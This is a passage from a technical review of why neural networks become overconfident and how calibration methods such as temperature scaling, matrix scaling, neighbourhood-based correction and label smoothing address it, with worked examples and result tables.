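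Here $\theta$ is the angle between the fitted and the true weights, $\sigma^{-1}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the fitted logit, and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The fitted logit determines how far the input lies along $\hat w$. Part of the true logit depends on that distance, which gives the first term. The rest depends on a direction the fitted model ignores, and it varies at random among inputs with the same stated confidence.

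Suppose the true weights have norm 2, the fitted weights have norm 2.2, and $\cos\theta = 0.95$. For a stated confidence of 0.90, the fitted logit is 2.197 and the first term is

$$\frac{2}{2.2} \times 0.95 \times 2.197 \approx 1.898.$$

Since $\sin\theta \approx 0.312$, the random term has a standard deviation of about 0.624. Without that term, the accuracy would be $\sigma(1.898) \approx 0.870$. Because $\sigma$ flattens at high logits, a random increase in the logit adds less probability than an equal decrease removes. Averaging over $Z$ therefore lowers the accuracy to about 0.854, which leaves the model overconfident by 4.6 points.

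Errors in both the norm and the angle contribute to the miscalibration. At a stated confidence of 0.90, accuracy would be 0.881 if the direction were right and the norm were still 2.2, and 0.875 if the norm were 2 and the cosine were still 0.95. With that cosine, the stated confidence would match the accuracy only if the fitted norm were about 1.78, which is smaller than the true norm.

Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, used this relation to correct the model's predictions. Their method estimates the angle between the fitted and true weights from the data, then mixes the fitted logit with random noise, using more noise when the angle is larger. If the weights are perpendicular, every prediction becomes the average label. They prove that this correction makes the model calibrated as $n$ and $d$ grow together.

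In classical statistics, by contrast, the number of weights $d$ stays fixed while the sample size $n$ grows. The calibration error is then random, of order $1/\sqrt n$, and about equally likely to be positive or negative. Ignoring constants, with 2,000 examples and two weights, the systematic error $d/n$ is 0.001, far below the random error of about 0.022. With 100 weights, the systematic error is 0.05, more than twice the random error.

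Bai and colleagues ran simulations with 100 inputs and between 400 and 10,000 examples. The model was overconfident at every sample size, and the formula matched the results closely. They also fitted a multi-class version to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, using 3,072 pixel values per image. To remove any mismatch between model and data, they replaced the real labels with labels sampled from the fitted model's probabilities, then refitted the model. The model was overconfident with both sets of labels, and more so with the artificial ones.

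Finite samples do not always cause overconfidence. Bai and colleagues replaced the logistic curve, in both the data and the model, with a curve very close to

$$\sigma(z) = \frac12 + \frac{z - \sin z}{4\pi} \quad\text{for } |z| \le 2\pi,$$

and changed the loss to match. The logistic curve bends downwards at every positive $z$, but this one bends upwards until the probability reaches 0.75. The exact minimiser is then underconfident at some confidence levels. In simulations, however, the underconfidence appeared only between 0.50 and 0.51. A curve that rises towards 1 must bend downwards eventually, and the theorem implies overconfidence wherever it does.

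These results do not predict the size of the gap in a deep network, because the theorem holds only when $d/n$ is small. They also cover only training without a penalty on the weights, and such a penalty would usually reduce the overconfidence. When there are more weights than examples, the loss no longer has a minimum, and the unlimited growth described in the previous section occurs instead.

### Simplicity bias

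A deep network can usually fit the same labels in many ways, so which solution it learns may depend on the optimiser. Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple patterns even when more complex ones would also fit.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using data in which they could define simplicity exactly. They ranked input features by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. A linear feature needs one piece. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate across five intervals, so the boundary needs four pieces.

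One dataset had a linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which could predict the label perfectly on its own. After training, Shah and colleagues scrambled some of the features and measured how well the logits still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scrambling the linear feature reduced the score to about 0.5, while scrambling all 49 slab features left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the logits. When they removed the linear feature before training, the same kinds of network learned the slab features and reached 100% accuracy.

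The result was similar with real images. Each input had a handwritten digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues suggest that simplicity bias contributes to overconfidence, because a network that uses only the simple feature stays confident even when every other feature contradicts that feature. They measured accuracy, class separation and logits, but not calibration. A network that uses a single feature can still be calibrated if its confidence matches how often that feature is right.

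Another of their experiments is stronger evidence that the optimiser matters. They added noise to the linear feature so that it could classify at most 95% of examples correctly, while each 7-slab feature could still classify all of them. Small fully connected networks reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data but only about 94% to 95% on new data. Since the networks still ignored the slabs, they had probably memorised most of the training examples that the linear feature misclassified.

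A solution with perfect accuracy on both training and new data existed, and the networks could learn it when the noisy feature was absent. When the feature was present, gradient descent led to a solution that fitted noise, and searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not prevent this. If the networks were nearly certain of all their answers, their expected calibration error (ECE) would have been about 5%.

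Simplicity bias is harder to test for in ordinary datasets. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier studies used partly artificial data because the field had no general definition of a feature.

Newer work suggests that simplicity bias depends on details of the optimiser. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version of Muon on linear networks and found that it loses the simplicity bias of gradient descent. In their experiments, networks trained with Muon had trouble learning structure shared between tasks, and they may be more likely to fit spurious features. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) qualifies that result by finding that noise from small training batches restores the order in which networks learn stronger features first.

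Dragutinović and colleagues link reliance on spurious features to a loss of simplicity bias, whereas Shah and colleagues blame the bias itself. Both could be right, because a preference for simple patterns helps when spurious patterns are complex and hurts when they are simple.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation could produce such a preference. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Once the network has used one feature to fit an example, the cross-entropy gradient on that example is small, so the example does little to train other features.

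Suppose every training input has a strong feature with value $3y$ and a weak one with value $y$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. A linear model gives them weights $a$ and $b$. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent keeps $a$ three times as large as $b$, because the strong feature receives three times the gradient. When the confidence reaches 0.99, the logit is 4.60, of which 4.14 comes from the strong feature and 0.46 from the weak one. By then, the gradient on the logit has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01.

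If the strong feature is missing from a new input, the model's confidence is only 61%, although the weak feature predicted the label perfectly in training. If the strong feature is reversed, the model picks the wrong label with almost 98% confidence.

Training does not correct the strong feature because ordinary examples have small gradients and the sample contains no example with that feature reversed. A single such example would have a gradient of almost 0.98, about 98 times that of an ordinary example.

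Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. A feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two interacting features of unequal strength, in a network so wide that it behaves like a linear model. Their theorem concerns the minimum of cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights. That minimum is unique when the penalty is positive, so any optimiser that reached it would produce this form of starvation.

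One test of the effect used coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Colour matched the label for 90% of the images in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, but for only 10% of the test images. A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy was 91.1% accurate in training and 23.7% accurate in testing.

The low test accuracy does not show a flaw in the optimiser. In the training data, colour predicts the label better than shape, which is right only 75% of the time. Even a predictor that used the true training probabilities would follow colour whenever the two conflicted, and its test accuracy would be 10%.

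On blank images that varied only in colour, the entropy of the network's predictions was 0.00, so it was almost certain of its answers. Even the training data did not justify that certainty, because colour had been wrong for 10% to 20% of the training images. The network had also fitted more training labels than colour alone could explain, which means it had fitted some of these exceptions. As in the cat-and-dog example in the previous section, this would have allowed the weight on colour to keep growing.

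Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on large logits, which they call spectral decoupling. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, and entropy on the blank images rose to 0.41. If the entropy is in nats, this corresponds to a confidence of about 86%, close to how often colour matched the label in training. The result is suggestive, but blank images are unlike the training data, and the method's settings were chosen with access to the test images. Entropy also measures only confidence, not calibration.

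One task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training classified 94.6% of all test images correctly but only 40.4% of those in the worst group. A version of spectral decoupling raised the worst-group figure to 83.2% using the same training photographs, so they contained useful information that ordinary training had not used. But spectral decoupling changes the loss by adding a penalty, so the improvement does not show that gradient descent itself caused the low accuracy.

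### Gradient descent and random search

A more direct way to isolate the optimiser's effect is to compare networks trained by gradient descent with networks found without it. The "guess and check" method draws random weights until a network fits every training label. If gradient descent favoured patterns that fit noise, its networks should do worse on new data than those found by guess and check.

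Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared SGD with guess and check on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, using 2,000 LeNet networks for each method. With a standard choice of starting weights, average test accuracy was 96.3% for SGD and about 83% for guess and check. Chiang and colleagues had earlier found the two methods similar, but Peleg and Hein traced that result to large starting weights, which made SGD nearly stop as soon as it had fitted the labels.

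Guess and check is too slow for larger samples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, instead used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many networks fit all the training labels and reach each level of test accuracy. Every weight in their networks was +1 or −1. The table shows the results for their basic network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). For random networks, it lists the most common test accuracy among those that fit the training data.

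| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent did better in every case, but its advantage shrank from 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. There were exceptions, such as a deeper network on MNIST, where the advantage grew from 8 to 13 points between 300 and 600 images.

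Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies networks that reconstruct a matrix from partial measurements. It proves that as these networks get wider, guess and check becomes no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. But in linear networks, greater depth makes guess and check almost perfect.

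Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random networks with ReLU units can generalise well if a much smaller network could explain the data. The small network has a huge number of near-equivalents among the large ones, and these outnumber the solutions that generalise badly. If $w$ and $d$ are the width and depth of the small network and $W$ and $D$ those of the large one, the error rate is at most of order

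$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. A weaker bound holds when some training labels are corrupted and the network has to fit those too. Part of the preference for simple solutions therefore comes from the architecture.

The theorem measures error against the uncorrupted labels, so it doesn't rule out overconfidence. If labels in new data are noisy too, a network can be as accurate as possible and still be too confident, like the one-weight model in the previous section.

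These comparisons don't settle the question for calibration, because they measure accuracy or error. Guess and check tests only which labels a network chooses, and in a ReLU network like Peleg and Hein's, shrinking all the weights by the same factor lowers the confidence without changing any answer. A random network's confidence therefore depends largely on the range the experimenter draws the weights from. A fair test would match the training loss of random networks and networks trained by gradient descent, then compare their ECE on new images.

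*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) comes closer to such a test. It compares the calibration of ordinary SGD on CIFAR-10 with that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples many networks in proportion to how well they fit the training data and how plausible their weights were beforehand. Sampling gave better calibration and accuracy than SGD in several settings. But it also averages many networks' predictions, which can lower confidence by itself. Deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, were among the best-calibrated methods on CIFAR-10, so the advantage over a single SGD network may come from averaging.

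*The Reliability Paradox* (2024) measured calibration and the use of shortcuts in language models fine-tuned to classify text. Shortcuts are patterns that work on the training data but fail elsewhere. Models that appeared well calibrated often relied more on shortcuts. If shortcuts were the main cause of a high ECE on familiar data, we would expect the opposite. We can infer little from this about calibration when the shortcuts fail.

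### Verdict

Too weak a penalty in the loss is not the cause of miscalibration. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily, and networks trained with it are usually well calibrated on their training examples. Weakening the penalty does cause overconfidence, as DP-SGD shows, but ordinary gradient descent does not weaken it.

The best-supported explanation for overconfidence is that the training sample is missing some cases. Bai and colleagues prove that missing cases are enough to cause it, since the exact minimum of the training loss is overconfident whichever optimiser finds it. Carrell and colleagues' comparison of fresh and repeated images also supports this explanation for deep networks.

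On artificial data, gradient descent can learn a pattern that fits noise even when a better one is available, which probably makes overconfidence worse. On small image tasks, however, it finds networks that generalise better than typical random ones. Nobody seems to have compared the calibration of these two kinds of network at equal training loss, so it is unknown how much gradient descent itself contributes to overconfidence.

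## Temperature scaling and other corrections after training

If overconfidence comes mainly from cases missing from the training sample, data the network was not trained on should contain the evidence needed to correct it. Post-hoc calibration uses such data to adjust a trained network's probabilities without changing its weights. The simplest method, temperature scaling, adjusts a single number and removes most of the expected calibration error (ECE) of many image classifiers.

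### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling as a calibration method in 2017. It has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Run it on labelled examples held out from training and record the logits.
3. Divide all these logits by a positive number $T$, the temperature, and find the $T$ that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on the held-out examples.
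4. For every new input, divide the logits by the same $T$ before applying softmax.

Suppose an image gets logits of 4, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$, which leaves the logits as they are, the confidence is

$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4} + e^{1} + e^{0}} = 0.936.$$

At $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.736. The predicted class stays the same, so temperature scaling does not change accuracy. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence towards $1/K$ for $K$ classes, and a temperature below 1 raises it towards 1.

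Finding $T$ is easy because the cross-entropy is a convex function of $1/T$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat p_{i,k}\, z_{i,k},$$

where $z_{i,k}$ is the original logit of class $k$ on held-out example $i$ and $\hat p_{i,k}$ is its probability after scaling. At the best temperature, the average logit of the correct class equals the average that the model's own probabilities imply.

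Suppose every held-out image has the logits 4, 1 and 0 in some order, and the correct class has the highest logit 70% of the time, the middle one 20% and the lowest 10%. The average logit of the correct class is then $0.7 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 1 = 3.0$. The average logit weighted by the softmax probabilities equals this at $T \approx 2.2$, where the confidence is 0.705, slightly above the accuracy of 0.70. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it can make these two averages equal but can't ensure that confidence matches accuracy at every level, as calibration requires.

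The examples used to fit the temperature must be new to the network. The two-class network described earlier had memorised its training set and predicted with 0.99 confidence on every image, although it was right on only 80% of new ones. On held-out images the best temperature is $\ln 99 / \ln 4 \approx 3.3$, which lowers the confidence to 0.80. On the training images, where the network is always right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero. Minimising the loss on held-out images thus corrects the overconfidence that came from minimising it on the training images, which is further evidence that the sample causes the problem rather than the loss.

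### Other post-hoc methods

Temperature scaling is a simplified form of Platt scaling, a method from 1999 for two-class problems. Platt scaling replaces the logit $z$ with $az + b$ and fits $a$ and $b$ on held-out data. Vector scaling extends Platt scaling to many classes by giving each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling computes each new logit as a weighted sum of all the old ones plus an offset. With 100 classes, temperature scaling fits 1 number, vector scaling 200 and matrix scaling 10,100.

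Histogram binning and isotonic regression work on probabilities instead of logits. Histogram binning sorts the held-out predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. Isotonic regression also fits a step function, but it uses the data to place the steps and never reverses the order of two predictions. For multiclass problems, Guo and colleagues applied these methods to each class separately and rescaled the results to add up to 1, which can change the predicted class.

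The table gives the ECE that they measured for some of their networks before and after correction.

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% | 2.66% | 4.99% |
| WideResNet 32, CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 2.32% | 2.57% | 24.44% | 3.01% | 5.85% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% | 2.09% | 13.24% | 6.48% | 2.35% |
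| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.0% | 0.58% | 0.81% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | – | 4.36% | 4.77% |

Matrix scaling made calibration much worse for all three CIFAR-100 networks. It had 10,100 parameters to fit and only 5,000 held-out images, so it could overfit those images as a large network overfits its training set. On CIFAR-10, where it had only 110 parameters, it worked about as well as the other methods. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, it failed to converge.

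Vector scaling can make every correction that temperature scaling can, but it did no better on these networks. Its fitted multipliers were nearly the same for every class, so it had nearly the same effect as a single temperature. Guo and colleagues concluded that "network miscalibration is intrinsically low dimensional".

### Testing the low-dimensional claim

Matrix scaling did worse in that comparison because it overfit, so the comparison could not show whether a more complex correction would help. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*. They applied temperature scaling first, then fit a matrix with a penalty on any departure from the single temperature. The penalty weakened as the number of held-out examples grew. The table shows how much each method lowered the test cross-entropy on CIFAR-100.

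| Network | Temperature scaling | Penalised matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.602 | 0.608 |
| WideResNet 32 | 0.858 | 0.869 |
| DenseNet-40 | 0.961 | 0.970 |
| LeNet | 0.134 | 0.273 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, achieves about 99% of the full matrix's reduction in loss for the three larger networks, but only half for LeNet. Plain vector scaling lowered LeNet's loss by 0.266, so most of the remaining improvement comes from giving each class its own correction. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, LeNet's ECE was 2.02% after temperature scaling and 2.09% after vector scaling. ECE doesn't reflect the benefit of vector scaling here because it covers only the predicted class.

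The claim also fails for many models of tabular data, such as customer records. In a rank test across 65 datasets and seven kinds of model, including boosted trees and two neural networks, temperature scaling did not differ significantly from no correction. Penalised matrix scaling beat every other method. Low-dimensional miscalibration therefore seems typical of large image classifiers but not of classifiers in general.

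Temperature scaling and Platt scaling can only apply a straight-line function to the logit, but there are theoretical grounds to expect more complex errors. If a network's logit is normally distributed within each of two classes, the correct log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities, plus a constant. This is a quadratic function of the logit unless the two variances are equal, in which case the squared terms cancel.

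### Ranking and scale

If a single temperature can calibrate a network, the network ranks its answers usefully but its logits are on the wrong scale, at least on average. This fits the earlier account of gradient descent, in which long training enlarges the weights and so multiplies the logits, since dividing by $T$ reverses that multiplication.

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes for each input. With two classes, it also preserves the order of inputs by confidence, but with more classes it may not. Suppose a 100-class network gives one image a logit of 7 for its top class and 0 for the other 99, and gives another image logits of 2 and 0 for two classes and −20 for the rest. Their confidences are 0.92 and 0.88 at $T = 1$, but 0.25 and 0.73 at $T = 2$, so their order reverses.

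Successful scaling does not show that the network has learned the right patterns. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues analyse two equally common classes with normal distributions that share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and have means on opposite sides of zero. A linear model has weights $w$, and the true probabilities correspond to weights $w^*$. Measure lengths and angles with $\Sigma$, so that $\|w\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$ is the spread of the model's logits within a class. The model is calibrated when

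$$\|w\|_\Sigma = \|w^*\|_\Sigma \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the fitted and true weights. Some rescaling always achieves this as long as the model does better than chance.

For example, let the true weights have length 2, the fitted weights length 3, and the cosine between them be 0.9. Calibration requires a length of 1.8, so $T = 3/1.8 \approx 1.67$ removes all the calibration error. Rescaling doesn't change the direction of the fitted weights, so the model still misclassifies 18.4% of inputs, compared with 15.9% for the best possible classifier. Temperature scaling can therefore perfectly calibrate a network that relies partly on noise, but the network will be less confident than a better one.

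### Refine, then calibrate

Temperature scaling also affects when to stop training. Practitioners usually keep the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. Because calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different times, that epoch is often the best for neither. A correction after training can remove calibration error but not refinement error, so Berta and colleagues choose the epoch with the lowest refinement error.

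After each epoch, the method fits a temperature on the validation data and records the remaining cross-entropy as an estimate of the refinement error. It keeps the weights from the epoch where this estimate is lowest and applies that epoch's temperature to them. To make this fast enough, it searches for $1/T$ by repeatedly halving an interval.

To test the method, they trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number images. They repeated each 300-epoch training run ten times, keeping 10% of the training images for validation. The figures below are averages after temperature scaling, so they differ only in the rule for choosing the epoch.

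| Network and data | Cross-entropy, lowest loss | Cross-entropy, lowest refinement | ECE, lowest loss | ECE, lowest refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
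| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Cross-entropy improved by 2% to 4% on the two CIFAR datasets and hardly at all on SVHN. Accuracy rose by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and barely changed elsewhere. These improvements are modest, but they require no change to the network or its loss.

On tabular data, the method helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller datasets were too noisy to interpret. Choosing the epoch by accuracy often gave poor cross-entropy there, even after temperature scaling.

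Either calibration error or refinement error can reach its minimum first. Berta and colleagues calculated both for logistic regression with a weight penalty, in the limit of many features and many examples. They varied the strength of the penalty instead of the training time, with a stronger penalty corresponding to stopping earlier. When most features were about equally informative, calibration error was lowest at a stronger penalty than refinement error was. When a few good features were hidden among many poor ones, the order was reversed. When the two best penalties were far apart, choosing the penalty by refinement error lowered the loss by up to 25%.

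### Mixed over- and underconfidence

A single temperature above 1 lowers confidence on every input, including those where the network was already underconfident. If overconfidence on some inputs offsets underconfidence on others, the best temperature may be close to 1, in which case the correction will do almost nothing.

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) includes an artificial example with three clusters of inputs. The true log-odds were 1 lower than the model's in one cluster, equal in another and 1 higher in the third. Where the model gives a probability of 0.73, the true probabilities in the three clusters are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. If the clusters are equally common, their average is 0.70, so a reliability diagram shows a gap of only 0.03 while the errors in two of the clusters are 0.23 and 0.15. Isotonic regression doesn't fix these errors,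 because it applies the same correction to all inputs with the same confidence.

To find such regions, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together. They then estimate each input's error by averaging the difference between outcome and confidence over its neighbours. A penalty prevents the network from fitting noise by isolating single examples. In the three-cluster example, the estimated errors correlated with the true ones at 0.95.

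They applied the method to 12 language models on four benchmarks: medical exam questions, two general knowledge tests and human preferences between pairs of chatbot replies. All 12 were base models, trained only to predict text. For each combination of model and benchmark, they found one overconfident region and one underconfident region. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. That region contained 41% of the test examples on average.

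Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration over the whole dataset, but their effects within individual regions were inconsistent, and they often made predictions worse where the model had been well calibrated. A correction based on neighbourhood averages reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions without making the well-calibrated ones worse. In several model families, errors varied more between inputs as the models got larger, so a single temperature may become less adequate for larger models. The neighbourhood method does not explain why a particular region is miscalibrated.

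### A theorem on overlapping classes

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, proved that temperature scaling must fail for some networks even if one chooses $T$ with full knowledge of the true probabilities. They consider networks that fit every training label with a large margin, give the other classes similar logits, and have outputs that change little near most training points. The classes overlap, so some inputs could belong to either of two classes.

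Take 100 classes in 50 pairs, and suppose that nothing distinguishes the two members of a pair. The true probabilities for any input are ½ and ½. The network has memorised its labels, so near a training point it is almost certain of that point's class and treats the other 99 alike. Temperature scaling can lower the confidence to ½, but it spreads the other half evenly over 99 classes when all of it belongs to one. The cross-entropy is then

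$$-\tfrac12 \ln \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 \ln \tfrac{1}{2 \times 99} \approx 2.99,$$

compared with 0.69 for the true probabilities. No other temperature does better. The excess of 2.30 is $\tfrac12 \ln 99$, and it grows with the number of classes at the same rate as the excess for uniform guessing, which is what the theorem states in general.

The predicted class in this example has a confidence of ½ and is right half the time, so the ECE is zero. The theorem therefore does not contradict the low ECEs that Guo and colleagues measured. It concerns the full list of probabilities for each input, and the failure occurs because memorisation has destroyed the ranking of the classes below the top one.

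Chidambaram and Ge's experiments are less convincing than their proof. On two heavily overlapping classes, the test cross-entropy after temperature scaling was 4.30. A very high temperature gives both classes a probability of ½ and a cross-entropy of 0.69, so the search for $T$ must have gone wrong. It must also have gone wrong on CIFAR-100 without added label noise, where the cross-entropy was 5.50 and uniform guessing gives 4.61. The cause is probably a convergence problem, since fixed, that Berta and colleagues later found in Guo and colleagues' implementation, which Chidambaram and Ge followed.

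They also compared these networks with ones trained using Mixup, which blends training examples, and found Mixup much better. But the 2023 paper *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* confirms an earlier finding that Mixup can give worse calibration than ordinary training once both networks have had temperature scaling.

### Changed data

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. If the data change after the temperature is fitted, the relation between confidence and accuracy can change too, and that temperature may no longer calibrate the model well.

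In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to recognise 25 broad categories, such as dogs and fungi, from 383 kinds of ImageNet object. They then tested the networks on 3,872 other kinds from the same categories, a change that is easy to overlook. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar kinds to 60.7% on new ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Its ECE rose from 2.5% to 21.7%.

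A temperature fitted on familiar kinds of input can correct only the small error visible there. Su and colleagues found that such corrections narrowed but did not close the calibration gap between familiar and new kinds. Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is the more serious problem because rescaling does little to improve how confidence ranks answers.

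Visible damage such as blur and noise lowered confidence more than normal-looking photographs of the new kinds did. When Su and colleagues adjusted the damage so that it reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the new kinds did, average confidence fell by 17.3 points, compared with 9.9 for the new kinds.

Hekler and colleagues found that post-hoc methods worked well on ordinary and mildly damaged images, but could leave a network worse calibrated than no correction when the damage was severe. One would expect this for the underconfident models in their study. Fitting on ordinary images gives such a model a temperature below 1, which removes the underconfidence that would have partly offset the effect of the damage.

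In the satellite experiment described earlier, Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperatures on clear images. These temperatures barely changed the ECE under cloud. At the heavier cloud settings, they increased the ECE slightly but still lowered the cross-entropy.

Several groups have tried to make corrections more robust to changes in the data. In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), Karandikar, Cain and colleagues chose $T$ to minimise a smoothed version of ECE instead of cross-entropy. This lowered ECE further on damaged CIFAR images, but ECE still grew with the damage. Other methods estimate a separate temperature for each input. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that they learn to do so from artificially altered validation data or from additional data of known types. But according to *When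 does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026), methods that fit a temperature for each node of a graph fail in the same way as ordinary temperature scaling when the data change.

Another correction gives more weight to the held-out examples that resemble the new data. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) lists two conditions for this to work when the mix of inputs has changed: each input must have the same label probabilities as before, and the held-out data must cover every type of input in the new data. The new kinds of object in Su and colleagues' experiment violate the second condition, because the held-out set contains no examples of them to weight. Correcting the confidence on those objects would require at least some labelled photographs of them.

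## Label smoothing and other changes to training

Post-hoc calibration corrects overconfidence after training. Other methods try to prevent it by changing the loss or the optimiser's steps. The most widely used is label smoothing, which replaces the fully certain labels in the training set with slightly uncertain ones.

### Label smoothing

An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing mixes this label with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

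$$\tilde y_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the network's probabilities equal these targets. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so the best margin is

$$\ln\frac{0.91}{0.01} = \ln 91 \approx 4.5.$$

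With an ordinary label, the best margin between the correct logit and the others is infinite. Label smoothing that lowers the correct class's target to 0.91 changes the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct logit from $\hat p_y - 1$ to $\hat p_y - 0.91$. When the confidence $\hat p_y$ exceeds 0.91, this derivative is positive, so gradient descent lowers the logit.

In the one-weight example from earlier, the training sample had no flipped labels, but 10% of labels in the population are flipped. With two classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05, so the confidence settles at 95% instead of approaching 100%. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it would settle at the correct 90%, but nothing in the training sample indicates that 0.2 is the right value.

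Smoothing also gives every input with the same label the same targets, however ambiguous the input is. The blurry photo is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. If its training label is "shirt", smoothing over ten classes gives "T-shirt" a target of 0.01, the same as "sandal". An unmistakable photo of a shirt gets the same targets.

More data would not solve this, because cross-entropy with smoothed labels is not a proper loss. If the true probability of class $k$ is $q_k$, the expected loss is lowest when the network predicts $(1-\alpha)q_k + \alpha/K$ instead of $q_k$. Even with unlimited data, the prediction that minimises the loss is a 55% chance of a shirt for the blurry photo, which is 5 points too low, and 91% for the unmistakable one, which is 9 points too low. On a small training set, this bias can offset the overconfidence that comes from memorising labels,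 but it can also overcorrect and leave the network underconfident.

Mukhoti and colleagues found cases where label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.05$ left networks underconfident. A WideResNet on CIFAR-10 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3% with smoothing and 3.2% without. Its best temperature with smoothing was 0.8, and a temperature below 1 indicates underconfidence. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 15.2% with smoothing and 15.3% without. Its best temperature was 0.7 with smoothing and 1.4 without, so smoothing had apparently replaced overconfidence with underconfidence of about the same size.

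### Calibration and distillation

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in 2016 to improve accuracy, and it lowered the error rate of their ImageNet classifier from 23.1% to 22.8%. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton published the first systematic study of its effect on calibration, *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, in 2019. They compared label smoothing with temperature scaling on two image tasks and on translation, where the model predicts the next piece of a German sentence. The table gives the ECE.

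| Network and task | Ordinary labels | Ordinary labels, temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | 7.1% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Transformer, English to German | 5.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

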